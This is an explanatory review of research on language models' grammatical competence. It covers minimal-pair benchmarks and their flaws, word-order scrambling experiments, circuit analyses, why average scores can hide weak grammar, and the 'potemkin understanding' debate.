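Gemma 4 probably had not forgotten so much grammar. When asked to choose, it scored 84.4% before post-training and 82.3% after. Chen and Jumelet scored the base models on plain text but put the sentences inside a chat format for the post-trained ones, and an isolated sentence about a points system would be unusual in a chat. They acknowledge that formatting may have contributed to differences between model families. Gemma 4 seems to have had knowledge that was evident when it was asked directly but not from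 sentence probabilities.

### Are the minimal pairs good tests?

A program generates BLiMP's sentences from templates, so some are strange, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the two sentences in each pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) reply in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that the strangeness could interact with the grammatical error, and cite evidence that implausible content can affect people's choices too.

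They also found that about half of BLiMP's 67 sets are uninformative, because a model can solve them without any grasp of sentence structure. In four of the six sets on subject–verb agreement, the verb comes right after its subject, so a model only needs to know which pairs of words usually occur together. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model could pass by making every verb agree with the first noun. That rule would fail on "In the cabinets, the key is rusty".

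Such shortcuts don't account for most of the scores. A very simple model that predicts each word from the previous four got 61.2% on BLiMP, well below GPT-2. But when testers use sentence probability, newer models have barely improved on GPT-2's result. Llama-3-70B, a far larger model, got 79.6% in the tests by Ide and colleagues. The high scores from asking for "Yes" or "No" suggest that some of the remaining errors come from the scoring method.

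MultiBLiMP avoids strange sentences by starting from real ones, but it covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. A model could get a perfect score without having learned word order or the use of cases. An automatic change meant to make a sentence ungrammatical can also leave it grammatical. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and in the annotated texts it did so 84% of the time when the subject came first. Jumelet and colleagues used such counts to exclude optional agreement and checked some of the pairs by hand, but they did not run a large study of native speakers' judgments like the one for BLiMP.

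Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) had 12 native speakers choose the better sentence in each of the 1,761 pairs in *QFrBLiMP*, a test of Quebec French whose pairs come from an official guide to correct usage. Average agreement with the majority ranged from 96% for choosing between the verb endings "-é" and "-er" to 70% for sentences that leave a preposition without its noun, so speakers evidently don't always agree with the guide.

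In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) found that at least half of the judges rejected the intended sentence for 5.5% of a BLiMP sample and 6.6% of the QFrBLiMP pairs. In one French pair, the judges split evenly over whether "the majority of Pierre's friends" should take a singular or plural verb. Other pairs have little to do with grammar. In one, 11 of 12 judges preferred a French word to the English loanword "plugs", but only two of ten models did. The other eight models' failures are evidence about their vocabulary, not their command of sentence structure.

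Native speakers' time is expensive, so Tang and Qu tried having three commercial language models check the labels instead. When the models chose between the two sentences of each BLiMP pair, they agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels most judges didn't support, while a single person caught 47%.

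The models also flagged many good pairs, and other models scored lower on these. Tang and Qu used ratings from Gemini 3.8 Flash to decide which pairs to remove from BLiMP and QFrBLiMP. Among pairs that most people supported, ten small open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini's ratings would have removed than on the rest. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

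Repeating the experiment in Dutch gave smaller effects in the same direction, 13.4 and 1.6 points. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so this kind of checking mainly makes models look better at grammar across the board. The Luxembourgish test described earlier used GPT-5 to check its sentences, so it may also have lost some difficult ones.

### How early models learn grammar

If minimal pairs measure grammar at least roughly, they can also show when a model learns it. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. The 7-billion-parameter version scored above 80% on a sample of BLiMP within its first 25 billion training tokens, and its score stayed stable after that.

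For comparison, they used short stories about false beliefs. In one, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them while he isn't looking, and the model has to predict where Ed thinks the keys are. OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens to do reliably better than chance, and its accuracy kept rising and falling. The threshold for grammar was 80%, which is harder to reach than better-than-chance accuracy, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much earlier the model learned the grammar. The result supports the distinction between formal and functional competence, at least for this one functional skill.

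Although 25 billion tokens is early in OLMo 2's training, it is more than a child would hear in a thousand years. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues estimate that a child hears around 10 million words a year. It is also more text than many languages have online. Chen and Jumelet found that 56 of their 101 languages have at most a billion tokens in Common Crawl. A model can learn some grammar from related languages, but OLMo 2's quick progress in English doesn't show that it would learn Luxembourgish as easily.

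### Preferring, judging and explaining

Hu and her colleagues can still claim that a wrong answer to a question about a sentence doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammar, especially if the model is small. But sentence probability doesn't show everything a model knows, since Gemma 4 and most of the models that Ide and colleagues tested did better when asked questions.

Dentella, Leivada and Günther can still claim that preferring the better of two sentences is a different ability from recognizing a bad one. A proofreader usually sees one version of a sentence and must decide whether it contains an error. A model that preferred the correct sentence in every minimal pair but answered "yes" whenever it was asked if a sentence was correct would catch no errors. M-GATE's yes-or-no questions are therefore a more relevant test than BLiMP for someone who wants a model to check documents, whatever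 causes the wrong answers.

Explaining a grammar rule is also a separate ability from following it. Many native speakers can't explain rules that they always follow, and models can explain rules that they don't reliably follow. On the Luxembourgish test, GPT-5 was far better at matching sentences with descriptions of their grammar than at picking the acceptable sentence in a pair. Scores on AraLingBench's multiple-choice questions about Arabic may also depend partly on what a model has learned from grammar books.

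As Song and colleagues point out, most leading commercial models don't give outsiders access to the necessary probabilities, so researchers can only ask these models questions or examine what they write. But the largest open models mostly do at least as well when asked as when their probabilities are compared, so a leading model is unlikely to fail just because it doesn't understand the question. When it misjudges a sentence, it may not have learned the rule, or it may have answered without working through the sentence. Many native speakers might also have given the same answer.

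## Why can a high average score hide weak grammar?

Some models do well on exams and still make grammatical mistakes, especially in languages with little text online. These mistakes are hard to detect from average exam scores, partly because of how averages are calculated and partly because of how models process sentences, which researchers understand less well.

### How little a few questions count

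Suppose 3% of the questions on a four-option test depend on a grammatical contrast, such as the difference between "the seller who sued the buyer" and "the seller whom the buyer sued". A model guesses blindly on those questions and gets 92% of the others right. Its expected score is:

> 0.03 × 25% + 0.97 × 92% = 90%

If the model handled the contrast as well as everything else, it would score 92%. Its complete inability to use the contrast lowers its score by only two percentage points. Wang and colleagues found larger shifts in MMLU scores when they only reworded the prompt.

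If a share *w* of the questions depends on grammar, and a model's accuracy is *g* on those and *a* on the rest, weak grammar lowers its average score by *w*(*a* − *g*). When *w* is small, even a very large weakness barely lowers the average.

There is a limit to how much weak grammar a high average can hide. After the correction for blind guessing, a model that scores 90% could have guessed on at most about 13% of the questions. If a quarter of MMLU's questions depended on fine points of grammar, the leading models could not have reached their scores without answering most of those questions correctly.

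The 3% figure is invented, and there is only indirect evidence that the real share is small. Skorobogat and colleagues found that strong models rarely misread exam questions, but this could be because the questions require little grammar or because the models are good at it. An evaluator could find out which by changing one grammatical feature in each question and counting how often the correct answer changes.

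The older GLUE benchmark gave grammar more weight than MMLU, which has no grammar subject among its 57. One of GLUE's nine tasks, CoLA, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is acceptable English. A model that scored 90 on the other eight tasks and 0 on CoLA would average 80, a drop that anyone comparing models would notice.

### When the content words are enough

A model can answer some questions without using their grammar, even when that grammar is complicated. In "the cat is chasing two balls", the word order shows who is chasing what, but so do the singular verb and the fact that balls don't chase cats. Linguists call this overlap "redundancy". Researchers have shuffled words to test how well models do without word order.

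Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this with classifiers built on BERT and two similar models, all far smaller than today's chatbots. They took GLUE examples that the classifiers had answered correctly, balanced them so that guessing would earn 50%, and changed one sentence in each. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" In a second test, they only swapped two nouns. These are the shares of answers that stayed correct:

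| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence acceptable? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2: is the review favorable? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

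The classifiers fell to chance on CoLA because they correctly rejected most of the shuffled sentences, while the answer key still listed half of them as acceptable. The drop is therefore a sign of competence, since it shows that models of this kind could detect scrambled word order when their task required it. On the other tasks, they mostly did not rely on word order.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi et al., 2021) found the same insensitivity to word order in models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models correctly answered scrambled versions of examples they had originally got wrong.

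Pham and colleagues argued that a system that truly understands language should reject shuffled sentences or do no better than chance on them. That standard is too strict, because a person who reads "'s thrilling film are performances the" can also tell that the reviewer liked the film. Swapping two nouns is a better test because it usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. But the right answer doesn't always change with the meaning, since a positive review usually stays positive when two of its nouns are swapped.

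Other researchers had trained models on shuffled text from the start, and those models also did well on GLUE. In reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) showed that such models had still learned some information about normal word order, partly because the earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into smaller pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. The paper also found that many tasks outside GLUE do require word order.

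Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested the redundancy explanation by training a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It succeeded 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where the meaning of the words shows their order, but only 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John", where either person could be the winner.

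They then measured how much the scrambled words reveal about each sentence in GLUE and similar tests. Their measure was log₂(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the probability a language model gives the original sentence and *q* is the probability the reordering model gives it after seeing the scrambled words. When this value was high, the answer from BERT's successor RoBERTa tended to stay the same after scrambling. The overall effect is uncertain, since its interval of −0.09 to 3.67 just includes zero. It also varied by task and was almost absent for film reviews but strong for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

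### Scrambled sentences and recent models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated such experiments on eight recent language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their main test was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For comparison they used ANLI, a similar test whose writers deliberately tried to fool strong models. They report how much of its advantage over guessing a model keeps:

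> *R* = 100 × (score on altered text − chance) / (score on original text − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, got 88.9% on the original MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. With every noun deleted, its *R* was 63, or about 68% accuracy.

When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words, the four open-weight models kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and at most 27% on ANLI. Among the GLUE tasks, performance again fell most on CoLA. The older classifiers that Pham and colleagues tested kept 51% to 79% of their above-chance performance on the five tasks other than CoLA. Newer models may rely more on word order, but the tasks differ between the studies, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled both sentences in each pair instead of only one, as Pham and colleagues did.

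Damaged text also makes models favor one answer, so ordinary accuracy can exaggerate how much ability they have lost. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Measured by ordinary accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but it kept 49% after a correction for this bias.

To test whether the models had memorized MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some pairs followed MNLI's style, in which a word like "not" often signals a contradiction, and others avoided such cues. With the nouns removed, all eight models did better on the pairs in MNLI's style. Memorization can't explain the difference because the models could not have seen any of the new pairs, so the cues probably explain it.

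The results for pairs without cues are the most relevant to grammar. The models got between 93% and 98% right on the intact sentences. When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, the seven models they tested this way kept 62% to 74% of their above-chance performance. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, still got about 79% right without articles, prepositions, pronouns or negation. The remaining words kept their endings and their order, so the sentences still contained some grammatical information. The pairs were also easy, and in most cases only one volunteer had checked the label.

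Their experiment with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, comes closest to a knowledge benchmark. Six models answered 1,519 yes-or-no questions. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had learned the answers in training. A model that has learned the answer can give it without processing the grammar of the passage.

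These experiments give good evidence that models can answer many questions about language or biomedicine from a few content words. None of them scrambled MMLU questions, so they don't show how much scrambling would lower an MMLU score. And a model that can answer questions without word order may still use it when it is available.

The evidence on whether models use word order is mixed. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), shuffling the words of the facts supplied with a question barely affected the models' answers. A model might restore the original order internally before answering, but in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models often explained a scrambled fixed expression correctly and then failed to put it back in order. This suggests that they can find the meaning without recovering the exact form.

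*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how pairs of models internally represent the same sentences. The similarity between the two models' representations was 0.47 when both read intact text, 0.44 when one read paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one read scrambled versions. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer of the network and much more in the middle. Word order evidently affects models' internal representations, even if many benchmark questions don't require models to use it.

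Language models may still handle word order less well than other parts of grammar. Ide and colleagues separated out the BLiMP sets in which both sentences in a pair contain the same words in a different order. Models did much worse on these sets than on the others with every scoring method the researchers used. People also found them harder, scoring 83.1% compared with 89.7% on the rest, so part of the models' drop probably reflects the difficulty of the sentences. If a model can answer a question from the question's content words alone, that question would not expose this weakness.

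### Separate mechanisms inside a model

A model could also be better at knowledge than grammar because different parts of the network produce them. Hanna and colleagues found limited support for this when they compared circuits, the parts of a model that each task needs. They compared the circuits for formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word, with those for functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

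Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, and also between two functional tasks. It was only 0.15 between two formal tasks, which is too little for the formal tasks to share a single grammar network.

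The circuits also overlapped more than chance would predict. Two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. Much of the shared structure consisted of multi-layer perceptrons, which appear in every layer of these models and were all part of every circuit. Circuits for tasks without language, such as bare arithmetic, had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks, so at least some of the shared structure is not specific to language.

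Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division between formal and functional tasks when they kept only one task's circuit active and tested it on a different task. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, the median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Across the two groups it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. The formal tasks also grouped together when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons. Even so, a circuit for one grammatical task usually recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

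If the mechanisms are partly separate, a model could have good knowledge and poor grammar, but the study does not include one that does. All five models got at least 92% on subject–verb agreement, while their accuracy on one functional task, tracking which object is in which box, ranged from 42% to 99%. The models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and were not trained as chatbots. Hanna and colleagues also chose tasks that models do well, because it is hard to find a circuit for a task the model can't do.

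A shortage of text in one language would produce good knowledge with poor grammar even if the same parts of the network handled both. A model can learn about the Peace of Westphalia from English or German text and then use that fact to answer a question in Luxembourgish, but it can't learn the Luxembourgish rule for dropping a final *n* in the same way.

### Scores that rise together can still be far apart

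Zbib and colleagues reported that Arabic language scores correlated at 0.88 with exam scores, yet they also concluded that models with good exam scores often had a poor command of Arabic. These claims can both be true. Suppose four models take a knowledge test and a grammar test:

| Model | Knowledge | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 50 |
| D | 90 | 60 |

To calculate the usual correlation coefficient, we subtract each test's average (75 and 45) from its scores, which leaves −15, −5, 5 and 15 in both columns. We then multiply the paired differences and add the products, which gives 500, and divide by √(500 × 500), which is also 500. The correlation is 1, the highest possible value, even though every model scores 30 points lower on grammar.

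The gap doesn't affect the correlation because the subtraction removes it. The correlation would still be 1 if the grammar scores were 30, 31, 32 and 33, even though the best model would be only three points above the worst. A strong correlation shows that models with higher knowledge scores tend to have higher grammar scores, but not that any of them is good at grammar.

*CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that uses published psychology experiments to compare models' judgments with people's, provides a real example of the difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people on the same experiments and fail on the same ones, but all the leading models remained far below the best agreement that the human data would allow. This correlation is across experiments instead of across models, but it also doesn't show how well the models do.

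A gap between two percentages doesn't prove a weakness either, because one test may be harder. M-GATE scores, for example, depended heavily on which sentences the linguists chose. In the table above, model D's score of 60 would be poor if native speakers averaged 95 on the grammar test, but quite good if they averaged 58. To judge how good a score is, evaluators need scores from people who took the same test, and AraLingBench and M-GATE have none.

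### Right on average, but not every time

An average score can hide a weakness even when every question on the test is about grammar. A model could score 80% on BLiMP by getting 80% right in each of the 67 sets, or by answering perfectly in 40 sets and guessing blindly in the other 27. The two models would need very different improvements, and the second would be useless to someone who needed it to handle one of those 27 points of grammar.

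Models can also apply the same rule correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another. Ide and colleagues found that accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell from 94.5% to 90.4%, averaged over models and scoring methods, when a relative clause containing another noun separated the subject from the verb.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency on tasks that people find easy. Its 544 questions are in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variations. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic, following instructions or common sense about physical objects.

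On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variations in each group, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. When one success in a group was enough, all five scored 100%, so they evidently had the necessary abilities but did not use them reliably.

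A drop of this size is less surprising given that a model with 97% accuracy and randomly distributed errors gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the errors were concentrated in a few groups of questions, the consistency score would stay close to 97%. The lower scores therefore suggest that the errors are spread over many groups, which makes them harder to predict.

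Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that models had failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the mistake looked absurd for such a capable model. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, so the benchmark is not evidence of weak grammar. But its method also applies to grammar: a test can ask for the same ability several times and count how often the model gets every answer right.

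This matters most for long texts, which give a model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets verb agreement right 97% of the time in some language, and its errors fall at random. A letter with 60 verbs would contain about two agreement errors on average, and only about 16% of such letters would contain none.

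## Does a correct answer show that a model understands the concept?

A model could make every verb agree with its subject and still misunderstand what it is writing about. Teachers test whether people understand a concept by asking a few questions and assuming that anyone who answers them correctly can handle the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption depends on a fact about people that may not be true of language models.

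They define a concept as a set of rules for deciding what counts as an example of something. "Haiku" is a concept because rules determine which poems are haikus, while "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact because it gives no rule to apply elsewhere. Their argument therefore applies to questions that stand in for a larger ability, such as an economics problem meant to show whether a student understands equilibrium, but not to questions a model can answer from a single fact, like the one about the Peace of Westphalia.

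### Why a few questions are enough for people

A haiku, on the usual English definition, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. There are countless ways to misunderstand this rule, but people fall into only a few of them. Someone who thinks that the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can easily expose the mistake. An invented example shows how the choice of question matters:

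| Interpretation of "haiku" | Poem 1 (5-8-5 syllables) | Poem 2 (5-7-5 syllables, about a river) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | not a haiku | haiku |
| 5-8-5 | haiku | not a haiku |
| any three-line poem | haiku | haiku |
| 5-7-5, except poems about rivers | not a haiku | not a haiku |

Suppose every person holds one of the first three interpretations. The examiner then needs to ask only about Poem 1, because anyone who rejects it has the right rule. A model that used the fourth interpretation would also reject Poem 1, but it would be wrong about Poem 2.

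Mancoridis and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each relevant text *x* the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

> If *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

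In the table, Poem 1 is a keystone set by itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it is right about everything in a keystone set but its *f* differs from *f*\*. Each text it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

*F*ₗ is the set of interpretations that models can have. Keystones are a valid test of models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, or even if *F*ₗ is only a subset of *F*ₕ, because a model could then misunderstand a concept only in ways that the examiner had already planned for.

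Even if this argument is right, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on more questions of the same kind. The argument raises doubt about whether the model can use the concept in other tasks.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models for potemkin understanding using definitions as keystones, since we normally trust that someone who can define a haiku understands what it is. Seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

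Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use it. In the classification task, the model said whether an example fitted the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an example that also met some extra conditions. In the editing task, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. These are the failure rates:

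| Model | Classifying, as published | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
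| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published rates for classification are twice the share of wrong answers. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% errors, so doubling puts guessing at 1 and perfect performance at 0. This is the same correction for guessing as for MMLU scores. The other two tasks have no such chance level, so their rates of 0.40 mean 40% of the answers were wrong.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, no human would give this combination of answers.

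They acknowledge that a single correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. A teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it. They therefore simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that models which passed these did only modestly better on further questions. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time would pass this test for only about 60% of concepts (0.95¹⁰).

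### Checking a model against itself

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or its answers may contradict each other. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each of nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether each text was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, which the researchers doubled to get an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03.

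Incoherent answers are also a problem for the mathematical framework, which assumes that a model has one interpretation *f*. A model that calls the same poem a haiku in one conversation but not in the next has no single *f* to compare with *f*\*.

The second procedure needs no human graders. A model first answers an MMLU question. If the answer is correct, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades all these answers, and should accept the originals and reject the altered ones. It gave the wrong grade about 31% of the time on average, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

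In one case, Claude could identify people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then posed the question of how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but later rejected that answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because wrong answers that the model fails to detect aren't counted. But the figure is a lower bound only if every counted disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some may have other causes. If the model is asked to add an error and makes only a harmless change, it is marked as failing for correctly accepting the result. The grading instructions also require all of an answer's reasoning to be right, so the model may reject a correct conclusion because of a small flaw in the explanation.

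The two automated measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had by far the highest incoherence scores but two of the three lowest rates on the MMLU procedure, while o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score and a rate of 0.66. Across all nine models, the rank correlation is about −0.34. Nine models are too few to show that the measures conflict, but there is no sign that they capture the same weakness.

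### People who can recite a definition

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding much. If so, a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands a concept either, and a model that can define a haiku but can't write one is making a mistake much like those people make.

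The objection weakens the claim that these failures are unique to machines. It weakens the practical finding less, because a correct definition is still weak evidence of understanding if 40% of attempts to use the concept then fail.

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, so their results don't show how far models differ from people. They instead give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. They chose those examples to make that point, so the examples don't show how a typical person would do on a typical question. The LessWrong post guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time.

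The post also argues that doubling inflates the results, and it halves every rate to undo this. That gives 20% for generating and editing, but the correct figure is 40%, because only the classification rates were doubled.

### Failures of understanding and failures of skill

Some of the tasks were hard for reasons other than the concept. For game theory, a model might have to produce a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake in the table, and one mistake made the answer wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. By contrast, Claude 3.5 failed none of the generation tasks on psychological biases, which asked for a short text showing two biases but not a third.

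Language models process text as tokens rather than sounds, so a model writing a poem may know what a rhyme is but have trouble finding one. GPT-4o recognized that its own line didn't rhyme, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that the model lacked the concept.

The classification task is less open to this objection, because the model only has to say yes or no. The models were still wrong on more than a quarter of the examples. They did worst on psychological biases, where the examples came from a Reddit forum called "Am I Overreacting". Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority view became the correct answer. Whether a worried boyfriend is "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

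All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may do much better. Related studies from 2026 still find gaps between stating an idea and applying it, but they also suggest that models have some of the ability they seem to lack and don't use it.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) deals with stories about what people know. Suppose Tom wraps a box of chocolates without realizing it is empty. A model may correctly say that Tom doesn't know this, but then predict that he will apologize as he hands over the present. On the SimpleToM test, models were 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points better at recognizing what characters knew than at predicting or judging their behavior. A Llama model had the largest gap, scoring 99.4% on the first kind of question and 27.5% on the second.

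Extra help in the prompt and further training each closed part of the gap. The improvement from prompting is better evidence that a model already had the ability, because training could have taught it something new.

Models can also apply a concept better than they can state it. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models saw labeled examples of a made-up concept, then sorted new cases and stated the concept. They sorted the cases much more accurately than their stated rules would have. The rules tended to be too specific, often listing nearly every feature of the examples. A test that relied on definitions would have underestimated these models.

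Models can also have trouble judging definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models detected terms used in the wrong context but often missed when a definition was incomplete, and they rejected some correct definitions. So the 94.2% in the potemkin study may partly reflect how often correct definitions appear in training text.

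Other failures depend on how likely the answer is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. People also find it easier to decode a sentence they half expect, but someone who knows the cipher can work through an odd sentence letter by letter. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

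### Following rules that nobody uses

One way to test how much models depend on familiar text is to give them rules that make the familiar answer wrong. In an early version, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100 instead of 89. Ananya reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did better than chance but far worse than in ordinary arithmetic.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used made-up languages to test the claim that a model's behavior depends only on surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur near each other. This is a strong version of the idea behind "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning.

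They described rules to the models in plain English and gave them no examples of correct output to imitate. The five systems were GPT-4o, the base version of Llama 3 (trained only to predict text), OLMo 2, Qwen3 with reasoning on, and Qwen3 with reasoning off. Each system did each task 50 times.

The simplest task used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". In one version, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeated what they had just read, both prompts should have produced about equally many rare pairs. This is the median share of rare pairs in the output:

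| System | No pairs in the prompt | Pairs listed, English story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3, base | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The low figure for Qwen3 with reasoning comes from counting its English reasoning as part of the output. Without that text, 62.9% of the pairs in its stories were rare. Merely listing the pairs had a small effect on every system. The instruction to use them had a far larger effect on all except Llama, whose two results were too close to tell apart.

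In the second group of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw", as in the invented example "She opened swimqw the door". When also told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all five systems chose verbs less similar to the main verb but marked fewer of them correctly. Verbs that occur together in English usually have related meanings, so the task went against a strong pattern in the models' training data.

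The last group required translation between two invented systems. In one task, the first system marks the past with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz", while the second marks them with "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw" respectively. A model that copied the endings would change the tense of every sentence. The model had to follow about 15 such rules at once. A harder task had about 17 rules and used mostly numbers and punctuation, so that correct answers shared no characters with the prompt.

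On the first of these tasks, all five systems came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. A model could do that just by copying suitable fragments from the prompt, but the second task rules this out. On that task, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 occasionally produced a perfect translation.

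### Abstraction without human-like understanding

Even a few perfect translations are strong evidence against the strong claim that models are parrots, because it is very hard to see how a model could produce them from surface patterns. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers and found only one of the phrases, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that the models represented at least some of what the rules meant.

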